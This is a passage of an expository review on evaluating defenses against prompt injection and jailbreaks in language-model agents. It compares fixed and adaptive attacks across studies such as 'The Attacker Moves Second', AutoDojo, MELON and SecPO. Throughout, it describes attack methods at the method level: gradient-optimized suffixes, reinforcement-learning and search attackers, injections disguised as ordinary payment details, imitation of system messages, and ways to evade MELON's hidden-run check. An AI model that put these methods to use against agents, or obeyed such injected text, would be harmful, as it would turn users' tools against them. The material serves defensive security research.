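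DataSentinel and MELON look for the effect of an injection instead of its wording. DataSentinel gives the outside text to a separate model along with an instruction to repeat a secret key. If the key is missing from the reply, something in the text has probably diverted the model. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. If the agent makes the same tool call, the call probably came from the outside text. DataSentinel and MELON both reported that very few attacks got through, but the checks fail if an injection influences the agent without influencing the check in the same way.

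*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reported adaptive attacks that got past all of these defenses, but evidence that fixed tests were too easy had appeared months earlier.

### Eight defenses against a tailored attack

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (March 2025), Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defenses, including Protect AI's detector, a perplexity filter, paraphrasing, sandwiching and further training on failed attacks. They ran 100 test cases from the InjecAgent benchmark on agents that used two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B.

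The attacker could see the internals of both the agent and the defense. Zhan and colleagues used GCG and related methods to add a string to each injected instruction, choosing the string to make the agent call the attacker's tool. Against detectors, the string also had to look harmless, so they minimized a combined loss,

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{detect}},$$

where the first term is low when the agent is likely to obey and the second is low when the detector is likely to let the text through. Carlini and Wagner had beaten image detectors in 2017 by targeting the classifier and detector together in much the same way.

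Without a defense, plain injections succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The defenses lowered the rate in most cases, with one reducing it to 12% on Vicuna. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense on every agent it was tested with. The paper points out that this exceeds the rate with no defense, but the undefended agents faced only plain injections, so the comparison doesn't show that the defenses made the agents easier to attack.

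Optimized attacks succeeded much more often when they were tailored to the defense. When the Llama agent was defended by paraphrasing, strings that GCG had optimized for an undefended agent succeeded 8% of the time, while strings tailored to the defense succeeded 54%. With the perplexity filter, the rates were 22% and 61%. Protect AI's detector caught 61% of the plain injections but only 1% of the tailored ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

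Sandwiching had looked strong on Vicuna partly because it led the agent to produce more invalid output, which counts as a failed attack. Zhan and colleagues didn't measure how much any of the defenses impaired the agent in normal use, and they attacked each defense separately, although a developer could combine several. Their attacker also had far more access than someone who can only send an email.

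### What fifteen rounds reveal

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at ICML, gave the attacker no such access. One language model attacks another, reads its reply and the score, and tries again, up to 15 times. The defending model starts afresh each time, as if in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles in 21 scenarios, with five contests per scenario for each pairing, or 945 in total.

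In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9% for Claude, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and they were still rising when the contests ended. (The conference abstract gives a slightly different range, 8.3% to 19.0%.) A test that gave each attacker one attempt would have found almost no vulnerability in any of the three models.

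Extra attempts alone don't explain the increase. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers who also had 15 attempts but couldn't see the earlier ones won none. In another experiment, attack success fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defending model could also remember earlier rounds.

The team also saved the successful attacks and replayed them. The attacks worked again in 67.2% of trials on the same model, but in only 11.8% on a different model. This is a problem for any benchmark made of saved attacks, since a model can resist most attacks found on other models and still be vulnerable to attacks designed for it.

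The models also had different weaknesses, which a single average does not show. In a larger follow-up with 60 contests per model, Claude revealed a protected password in 38 and Gemini in 12. Attempts to get a research paper accepted by inventing reviewers' scores succeeded 47 times against Gemini and never against Claude. Adding a paragraph that told the models to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it reduced successful attacks in the research-paper scenario from 13 of 45 to none. In the password scenario, attackers succeeded 18 times out of 45 with or without the added paragraph.

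Only 11 of the 21 scenarios involve instructions hidden in outside data, and the defending models had no real tools to misuse. The attacking models may also have refused to write some attacks that a person would have tried. The low rates therefore do not guarantee safety, and the experiments are more useful for showing how much a result depends on the rules of the test.

### AutoDojo and its small budget

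AutoDojo, first released in June 2026, applies the same principle to AgentDojo. It keeps the tasks and the automatic scoring but writes new injections for each combination of agent and defense. The attacker doesn't know which defense is in place and learns only how often an injection succeeds. For an injection $x$ and a set $C$ of user requests that lead the agent to read it, the score is

$$S_C(x) = \sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}[\text{the agent carries out the attacker's goal in case } c].$$

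Adding up successes over several requests reflects the position of a real attacker, who plants one piece of text without knowing what each user will ask.

AutoDojo starts with injections from existing attacks and ranks them by score. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then examines the ranking, suggests why some injections did better, and writes a new one. AutoDojo tests this injection on the defended agent and adds the result to the ranking. After only six rounds, it keeps the best new injection.

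Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses in three classes. Prompt-level defenses change how outside text is presented to the agent, filters remove suspicious text, and system-level defenses limit what the agent can do. The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 AgentDojo test cases. The fixed attack comes with AgentDojo, and the last column shows ordinary tasks completed with no attack.

| Defense | Class | Fixed attack | AutoDojo | Tasks completed |
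|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder of the user's request | Prompt-level | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt-level | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | System-level | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
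| DRIFT | System-level | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | System-level | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | System-level | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

The paper highlights five defenses that had kept the fixed attack's success rate low: PIGuard, Protect AI, DataFilter, DRIFT and Progent. AutoDojo raised the success rate against all of them except Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls. The full results, which cover ten defenses, show that CaMeL and ROPE also held.

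PIGuard's result is the clearest example of how fixed tests can mislead. PIGuard appeared to stop everything when tested with the standard attack, but just two rounds of AutoDojo succeeded 26.0% of the time. Twelve rounds raised that only to 30.8%. Telling the attacker why each attempt had failed, including PIGuard's internal scores, reduced success to 23.4%. The new injections got past the filter more easily but were less effective at directing the agent.

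AutoDojo did worse than the fixed attack against several weak defenses, and when there was no defense, because Ma and colleagues required it to produce new text even though a blunt command already worked. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better, so the higher of the two success rates is the better guide to risk. Ma and colleagues ran the evaluation only once, so small differences mean little, including the two test cases that separate Progent's rates.

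The choice of model often mattered more than the choice of defense. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defense, so almost any defense tested on that model would look excellent. AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard was 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.1% on GPT-5.4-mini. The 28.0% figure therefore comes from an older model that is easy to attack. On the stronger DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard blocked all fixed attacks, but AutoDojo succeeded 8.2% of the time. PIGuard also cut task completion on that model from 89.5% to 54.4%.

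A defense also has to leave the agent useful in new settings. Progent lowered GPT-4o-mini's task completion on AgentDojo by only 3.5 points. On AgentDyn, a more open-ended benchmark, the model completed 6.7% of tasks with Progent and 46.7% without it. ROPE kept task completion on AgentDyn at 43.3%, with an attack success rate of 2.9%.

AutoDojo deliberately limits its attacker. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested defenses against an attacker with full knowledge of the defense and the user's task, and many more attempts. This attacker succeeded between 29.5% and 82.0% of the time against defenses that had done well against fixed attacks. The team's own defense reruns each proposed action with the commands in outside text weakened. Its attack success rate was 0% under fixed attacks and 6.6% under the adaptive attack on Gemini 2.5. The 6.6% figure comes from the team attacking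 its own defense, and earlier evaluators in that position often stopped too soon.

### Why the task matters

Some of the variation in these results comes from what the user asks the agent to do. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much they leave to outside text. When a user asks the agent to change an address and gives the new one, the request specifies both the action and its details. A request to pay the bill in a certain file specifies the action, but the agent has to read the amount and the recipient from the file. A request to do everything on an online to-do list leaves even the choice of action to whoever wrote the list.

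Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user's request was fully specified, 31.1% where it left details open and 54.2% where it left the action open. Against Protect AI's detector, the rates were 3.9%, 18.5% and 45.8%. The open-action group has only 24 cases, so its percentages are rough. AgentDyn has 114 such cases, and the rates for PIGuard rose in the same order there, from 5.5% to 15.7% and 26.3%. The pattern disappeared in AgentDyn's everyday-assistant tasks, perhaps because the agent took similar steps and read similar text whatever the user had asked.

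Detectors struggle when an attack looks like ordinary data, as it can when a user asks an agent to pay a bill using the payment details in a file. AgentDojo's fixed attack puts an obvious command to the assistant in the file, and PIGuard removes it. In one of AutoDojo's successful attacks, the file contained no sentence that read as a command, only payment details of the kind a bill normally has. PIGuard passed the file on unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker. Nothing about the wording was out of place, because the user had asked the agent to take those details from the file, so a detector would have needed information about which account was the right one.

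System-level defenses don't depend on wording in this way. Under Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, attack success stayed at or below 11% for all three kinds of AgentDojo task. AgentDojo's original paper had already tested a simple defense of this kind, a tool filter that makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any outside text. An agent that has chosen only tools for reading email can't then send money. The filter cut attack success on GPT-4o to 7.5%, but in 17% of the test cases the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

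The filter might also fail if a user gives the agent several tasks in a row, because an injection could take effect later, when a suitable tool becomes available. AgentDojo did not test this. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) found no benchmark that covered attacks building up over several sessions.

For the most open-ended requests, it is unclear what a successful defense would do. If a user tells an agent to complete every item on a list that strangers can edit, a stranger's new item is an instruction the user has told the agent to follow. Ma and colleagues count such cases as successful attacks, while He and colleagues exclude them from what AttriGuard is meant to prevent. A defense can therefore score differently on two benchmarks partly because the benchmarks differ on whether following such an instruction counts as a failure.

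## The 2025 study that broke twelve defenses

In October 2025, fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations released *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections and got past all of them. The USENIX Security conference published the paper in 2026. Its main contributors were Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini, Chawin Sitawarin, Sander Schulhoff and Florian Tramèr. Carlini and Tramèr had broken many image defenses by 2020. Sitawarin had helped build StruQ, one of the twelve defenses, and Schulhoff wrote the article the paper cites for prompt sandwiching, also among the twelve.

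Nasr and colleagues adapted existing types of attack to each defense and devoted substantial resources to them. Three of the twelve defenses add or mark text in the prompt (spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO), and three train the model (circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign). Four are detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor), and two run hidden checks (DataSentinel and MELON).

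### The attacker's access and budget

The paper defines three levels of attacker access, one white-box and two black-box. At the higher black-box level, the attacker sees the model's reply and the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. At the lower one, the attacker sees only the finished reply.

The attacker's level of access varied between experiments. One attack used gradients, several used token probabilities, and others relied mainly on the defended system's behavior. When attacking detectors, the team also gave its program the detector's confidence score, which a stranger sending an email would not normally see.

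Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power at every level because they wanted to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers usually make the same assumption, so that a tester's limited computing power doesn't make a defense look stronger than it is. The team made an exception for defenses that, like good ciphers, would take more computation to break than current technology can deliver, but not for those that a cluster of graphics processors can defeat in 24 hours.

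### Four ways to run the same loop

All the attacks repeat four steps. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores each one, selects the most promising, and uses them to update how it produces the next batch. These steps can use gradients, reinforcement learning, search or human ingenuity.

The team used the gradient version of the attack, GCG, only against RPO. They consider gradient attacks on text unreliable because a small change of wording can change a model's behavior greatly and unpredictably. They generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

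In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model writes an attack, receives the defended system's response and a score, and tries again. Training then adjusts the attacking model's weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely. The model also received the methodology section of the defense's paper. Against DataSentinel, its early attacks failed and scored low. Partway through training, it found a few attacks that partly worked and quickly improved them. A tester who stopped before that point would have concluded that DataSentinel was robust. Scores against the other defenses rose more gradually.

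The search version keeps a collection of earlier attempts and does not change the attacking model's weights. The model sees a sample of these attempts with their results, then writes new ones. A yes-or-no result would not show whether failed attempts were improving, so a second language model grades how close each one came. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per test case, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

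The fourth version was a public competition with more than 500 participants, who followed the same steps by hand. They wrote an attack, watched what the agent did and revised the attack.

The team chose the attack it thought most likely to work on each defense and mostly used the same benchmarks as the defenses' developers. For AgentDojo, it took 80 test cases from the Slack, travel and office environments and left out the banking environment, which it considered less realistic. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

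### The results

The table compares the study's automated attacks with earlier results, which come from the defenses' own papers where possible. The figure for prompt sandwiching comes from the original AgentDojo paper. A dagger (†) marks a rate that Nasr and colleagues measured themselves, using AgentDojo's fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | Earlier attack success rate | Main attack in the study | Result |
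|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Below 2% | Search | 95% or more |
| Prompt sandwiching | 27.8% on GPT-4o | Search | 95% or more |
| RPO | 15.7% on GPT-4 | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | 3.8% on Llama 3, 9.8% on Mistral | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Below 2% for handwritten attacks, 58% for GCG | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | 1.9% | Search | 96% |
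| Protect AI | 15%† | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 26%† | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | 0%† | Search | 71% |
| Model Armor | 28%† | Search | 90% |
| DataSentinel | Almost no attacks missed | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | 0.24% on GPT-4o, 1.27% on Llama 3.3 | Search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |

DataSentinel's result is not an attack success rate. Its developers had tested whether an attacker could make a model perform a task other than the user's, such as sorting spam instead of judging whether a text is positive or negative. The attack got past the detector in every case, and the model then performed the attacker's task about as accurately as with no defense.

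The paper slightly oversimplifies when it says that most of the defenses originally reported attack success rates near zero. Chen and colleagues had themselves reported the 58% rate for StruQ, and RPO's developers had published weak results on HarmBench. For spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, Nasr and colleagues mention rates "as low as 1%" under AgentDojo's fixed attack, but in their detailed results that figure is for spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist such attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time with spotlighting and 30% with no defense. PromptGuard and Model Armor made almost as little difference. For these three defenses, running a fixed attack with and without the defense would have been enough to raise doubts.

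The detectors failed for much the same reason as the image detectors of 2017. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary business text, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate messages. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

Nasr and colleagues compare the three training-based defenses to early adversarial training on images, which protected a classifier only against the weak or precomputed attacks used to train it. Adversarial training worked better when developers kept generating new attacks against the current model. Many successful attacks on StruQ and Meta SecAlign imitated messages from the system that runs the model, which these defenses train the model to trust.

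Combining defenses did not reliably help. With PIGuard in front, the search succeeded 64% of the time against Meta SecAlign and 61% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which Meta SecAlign was made. Meta SecAlign's extra training therefore did not lower the success rate, although the median successful search needed 93 queries instead of 45.

### Why MELON's guarantee did not hold

MELON had been one of the most promising defenses. It compares an agent's tool calls with those from a second run in which the user's request is hidden. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested it on all 629 AgentDojo cases with four fixed attacks. They also examined 66 attacks that had got through, and in 73% of them the attacker's goal required only a text reply, such as a recommendation to buy something expensive. MELON could not have detected these because it compares only tool calls.

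The search found a different weakness: some injections triggered the attacker's tool call in the normal run but not in the hidden one. Without information about the defense, the search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. When the attacking model was given information about how MELON worked, it quickly learned to target this weakness, and the success rate rose to 95%.

The MELON paper has the word "provable" in its title and offers a mathematical guarantee for an extended version with $n$ hidden runs, each using a different substitute for the user's request. This version measures how similar the agent's actions are in the normal run and in each hidden run, then raises an alarm if the average similarity is above a threshold $\theta$. Let $\mu_V$ be the expected similarity when an attack is under way. If $\mu_V > \theta$, then

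$$P(\text{attack missed}) \le e^{-2n(\mu_V-\theta)^2}.$$

The chance of missing an attack therefore shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. But an attacker who can make the agent behave differently in the hidden runs pushes $\mu_V$ below $\theta$, and the bound no longer applies. Adding runs then makes a miss more likely, because the average settles more reliably below the threshold. The bound also assumes that the runs are independent, although the agent reads the same injected text in all of them. Zhu and colleagues proved that averaging removes random errors, but they had to assume that attacks would keep producing similar actions in both runs.

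### What the defenses added on different models

Nasr and colleagues also ran the search on undefended models, so readers can see what each defense added. The table shows their results for seven defenses on two models, with percentages rounded.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Median queries to success on Gemini | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
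| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, whereas the search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defense.

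The same column also shows more protection than the paper's conclusions suggest. Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-based defenses made models no more robust, yet spotlighting lowered the success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. With 80 test cases, sampling error alone is unlikely to produce a gap of 28 points. On the other hand, the team ran the search only once per case, and its results vary a lot from run to run. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger budget, for example several searches in parallel, would achieve a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini too. That seems plausible, but they did not test it. (Protect AI's 81% does not mean that the detector made GPT-5 Mini easier to attack, because the team left out some injection tasks when testing it.)

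### The human competition

The competition offered $20,000 in prizes. In each challenge, participants saw a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo and wrote text to plant in the data the agent would read. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and then learned whether the attack had succeeded. Shorter successful attacks earned more points, which gave people a reason to keep experimenting after their first success.

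The organizers hid the models' names and did not tell participants whether a defense was in place, so participants adapted to the agent's behavior rather than to the defense's design. They still beat every challenge. Nasr and colleagues counted 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

The study tested both the human attacks and the search on 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defense. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries, and at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. The paper's opening chart shows the participants' result as a 100% success rate for human red-teaming.

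That 100% describes the group, not any one person. Suppose each of $n$ people has an independent chance $p$ of beating a scenario. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 200 people each have a 2% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 98% of the time. Real participants differ in skill, and not all of them tried every scenario, but the group's chance of success still rises with the number of people. The search had one run per scenario, with no restarts.

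Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, so there is very little data for comparing the search with individuals. The best of them succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, slightly more than the search, which did better than the other two. Nasr and colleagues caution that people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios. The results support the conclusion that a large group found weaknesses the search had missed, but they do not show that a typical person is better than the search at finding them.

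The group total can still be the right number for a developer to look at, because a popular service has many attackers, and once one finds an attack that works, others can copy it. A single hired tester's success rate would be a poor measure of that risk.

The paper also reports the share of individual submissions that succeeded, which was usually low. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, the share was 11.1% without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON lowered the share on five of the six models tested, but the other four defenses in these results did not do the same. Across all five defenses, the share was higher with the defense than without it in 17 of 30 comparisons. With Protect AI's detector, the share rose from 12.8% to 32.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning.

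These numbers probably reflect differences among the participants more than differences among the defenses. Some people submitted many hopeless attempts, possibly with scripts, while others kept refining an attack that already worked. Nobody assigned participants at random to the defended and undefended versions, and each defense was tested on only one pairing of user task and attacker goal. A higher share with a defense in place therefore does not mean the defense made the agent easier to attack.

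### Four lessons

Nasr and colleagues draw four lessons, the first of which is that small, fixed tests are weak. Developers often build a defense around known attacks and hope it will also stop new ones, but real attackers look for something new. The paper describes defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks as "often among the easiest to break". Its own results are mixed on this point. The attack success rate against MELON rose from 0% to 89% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but PIGuard had the best score of the four detectors under both the fixed attack and the search.

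Tests with fixed attacks can also rank defenses wrongly. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The method that did better on fixed attacks did worse against a model trained to break it, with 57.4% of attacks succeeding, compared with 37.0% for the other method.

The second lesson is that automated attacks can break a defense but cannot certify one. The team's attacks are less reliable than PGD is on images, so a defense that survives them may still be weak. Nasr and colleagues also warn developers against aiming only to beat these attacks. They think an evaluation should show that the strongest possible attempts to break the defense failed.

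They also recommend continued human testing. AI companies should tell their red-teamers exactly which defenses are in place, which the competition did not do. Academic researchers should spend some time attacking their own defenses by hand, since they often know best where these might be weak, and should release them in a form that others can easily try.

The last lesson is that a language model or classifier that judges whether an attack worked can itself be fooled. In the StruQ experiments, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times. This worked because language models tend to echo repeated text, so the high score showed little about StruQ. Such errors make a defense look weaker than it is, so the team checked its successes by hand.

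### How far the results reach

The twelve defenses cannot be ranked by their attack success rates, such as 100% on one benchmark and 95% on another, because success meant different things. Against StruQ it meant getting a model to produce a chosen phrase, against circuit breakers it meant getting a harmful answer, and on AgentDojo it meant getting an agent to misuse its tools.

The defenses are also hard to compare because they faced different attacks. The detectors faced search and human participants but not reinforcement learning, while StruQ and DataSentinel faced only reinforcement learning. A different attack might have done better against PIGuard, so the 71% success rate against it is a minimum for what an attacker can achieve. Nasr and colleagues said they were not trying to compare defenses.

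A success rate of 95% means that the search found a working attack for 95% of the test cases, after anywhere from one to 800 queries, not that 95% of attempts succeeded. Among successful searches on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13 queries with no defense and 46 with PIGuard. An attacker who can send only one email and gets no feedback would do much worse. The study was not designed to measure how much time or money a defense adds to an attack.

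Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve defenses to cover a range of techniques rather than at random. They left out defenses that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any outside text, such as CaMeL and AgentDojo's tool filter. They reasonably explained that an injection can't change a plan the agent has already made, so the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen cases. They added that such defenses suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. But five members of the team, including Carlini and Tramèr, had helped develop CaMeL, so they had a stake in one of the excluded defenses.

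*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to test defenses that control an agent's actions, such as CaMeL and Progent. The proposed attacker knows the defense's rules and looks for ways around them, for instance by disguising where data came from or persuading a user to approve a harmful action. The paper leaves open whether these defenses would survive a strong attack of this kind. AutoDojo's later results for CaMeL and Progent were encouraging, but its attacker had a small budget and did not know which defense it faced.

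Other researchers have since found much the same in the categories the study covered. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks with six adaptive ones, three based on search and three on reinforcement learning. On both models tested, the adaptive attacks succeeded more often against every category of defense.

### Replies from the developers of Meta SecAlign

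Chen and colleagues, who developed Meta SecAlign, have accepted the result. The September 2026 version of their paper says that the model "cannot resist strong adaptive attacks" and that prompt injection remains unsolved. They also ran their own adaptive test on a benchmark of simple instructions, and GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter model. That is half the rate for the undefended model, but far above the 1.9% success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack.

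Two of them, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, later looked for the cause with a group that included Sitawarin, who had run the search attack in the 2025 study. Their paper, *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), identifies two faults in Meta SecAlign's training. One, which Nasr and colleagues had already pointed out, is that the model trained only on simple, prewritten injections.

The other fault lies in the training formula, which compares the new model's preferences between answers with those of the original model. But the original model is looking at the same injected text, which it tends to obey, so the comparison holds the new model close to the behavior it is supposed to unlearn. SecPO instead shows the original model a clean copy of the input. For an answer $y$, the quantity that enters the training loss becomes

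$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{injected}}) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ the original. The developers always have the clean copy, because they add the injections themselves.

The new defense combines this formula with training on much stronger attacks, which a program generates against the model as it learns. Chen and colleagues ran the search attack from the 2025 study on AgentDojo, with 800 attempts per task. It succeeded in 78.8% of cases against Meta SecAlign and 8.8% against a version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B trained with the new method. For the most successful of three adaptive attacks, the rates were 94.0% and 13.3%. The stronger training attacks lowered success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the test, and the new formula lowered them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

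SecPO's own developers produced these results, using attacks that other researchers had designed before SecPO existed. The search adjusts its attempts to the system it faces, which makes this a much harder test than the one Meta SecAlign originally passed. It still isn't the same as having an outside team study SecPO and design an attack around it. Nasr and colleagues did that with MELON, and their success rate rose from 76% to 95%.

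## Why the same mistake came back

Developers ran an attack, saw it fail and concluded that their defense worked, first before 2020, then with diffusion purification and later with language models. In many cases the attack was too weak to show whether the defense worked. The table sorts the main examples by what made the robustness score too high.

| Cause | Before 2020 | Diffusion purification | Language models |
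|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty optimizer | Seven of nine ICLR 2018 defenses | DiffPure, GDMP, MimicDiffusion | Circuit breakers under the embedding attack |
| Fixed attack set | Several of the detectors re-tested in 2017 | GDMP's headline figures | Spotlighting, PIGuard, MELON |
| Training on attacks like those in the test | Early adversarial training | Rare, since purifiers train on ordinary images | R2D2, RPO, Meta SecAlign |
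| A single random trial | No clear case | DiffPure, MimicDiffusion | Circuit breakers, with one reply judged per request |
| Unreliable judge | Not a problem, since labels are right or wrong | Not a problem | Possible, but judges often err the other way |

Faulty optimizers explain most of the inflated scores on images. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) introduced a test for this fault in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They modified each defended network slightly to guarantee that every image had an adversarial example, then ran the attack originally used to evaluate the defense. An attack that fails on the modified network is too weak to test the real defense. The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defenses failed the test, while stronger attacks that broke those defenses passed it.

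DiffPure's developers had in fact attacked their own defense from end to end, but with inaccurate gradients.

A more basic problem was that nobody had designed attacks for many language-model defenses. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that developers usually reused prompts that had worked on earlier models, or ran a general attack such as GCG with modest compute and without adapting it to the defense. SmoothLLM and RPO were among the exceptions. Nasr and colleagues call this testing "strictly worse" than testing in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. That seems too harsh, because Tramèr and colleagues found almost no adaptive tests of image defenses as late as 2017.

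Nasr and colleagues also suggest how the habit arose. In most of computer security, people find the best attacks and use software only as an aid. Image classifiers were unusual because efficient programs such as PGD beat anyone working by hand. Researchers then took the same automated approach to language models, but automated attacks on text are slow, need a lot of tuning and often do worse than skilled people. Without an efficient program that worked well, testers fell back on fixed lists.

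Keeping a benchmark's list of attacks secret only partly helps. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses known attacks but does not disclose which ones, so developers can't easily train on them. It is still a static test, and it covers only single messages.

A test can also include several attacks that are much alike. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, use this to explain R2D2's uneven results. Many automated jailbreaks try to make a model begin its reply with a set phrase of agreement, and R2D2 was trained against GCG attacks with that goal. It also resisted AutoDAN, which targets the same phrases, but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which depends much less on them.

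Tests of language models have a similar single-trial problem. Beyer and colleagues note that most jailbreak tests make the model choose the most probable token at every step, which gives the same reply each time. Real chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness, so a model that refuses in the test may comply in some real conversations.

### What zero successes in 300 attempts show

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts to break a safeguard and none succeeds. If each attempt independently has a probability $p$ of success, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest $p$ that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

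$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. Beyer and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which also allows for error in the other direction and would put the upper limit at 1.2%. They want papers to report such intervals because common jailbreak datasets have only 100 to 500 prompts. With 75 successes in 150 attempts, for example, the interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

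The calculation applies only to further attempts from the same source, because $p$ depends on both the safeguard and how the attempts are produced. It doesn't cover an attacker who searches for a prompt that gets past the safeguard. An attacker who can see which failed attempts came closest to succeeding doesn't have to draw prompts at random.

An image example shows roughly how much a deliberate search gains over random changes. Suppose a classifier's score responds equally strongly to each of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 picture, and the attacker changes every value by the same small amount. If every change pushes the score the wrong way, the total effect is 3,072 times that of one change. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55, times that of one change. The deliberate attack is therefore about 55 times as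 strong as a typical random one of the same size, and no realistic number of random tries would match it.

The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues use random noise to check whether a white-box attack is working properly. They suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image and confirming that these succeed less often than the attack. If all 10,000 fail, random noise probably succeeds less than 0.03% of the time on that image, but PGD might still succeed.

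PIGuard is a real example of the same error. It blocked all 389 of the AgentDojo fixed attacks it was tested on, so the formula would put the attack success rate below 0.8%, but AutoDojo reached 28%. Even for fixed attacks in general, 0.8% would have been too optimistic, because all 389 cases used the same basic message. A detector that recognizes that message will block it every time, however many cases the test contains.

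### An image defense broken in 2024

The difficulty of testing language models cannot be the whole explanation, because image defenses kept failing too. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a classifier that takes as input several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. It combines predictions from many layers of the network by a rule meant to stop any one layer from dominating. They reported about 72% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and about 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, without adversarial training.

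When Fort and Lakshminarayanan optimized an image to make the model classify it as a particular class, the result looked like that class to people as well. This suggested that the model's gradients carried real information and that gradient-based attacks would work properly.

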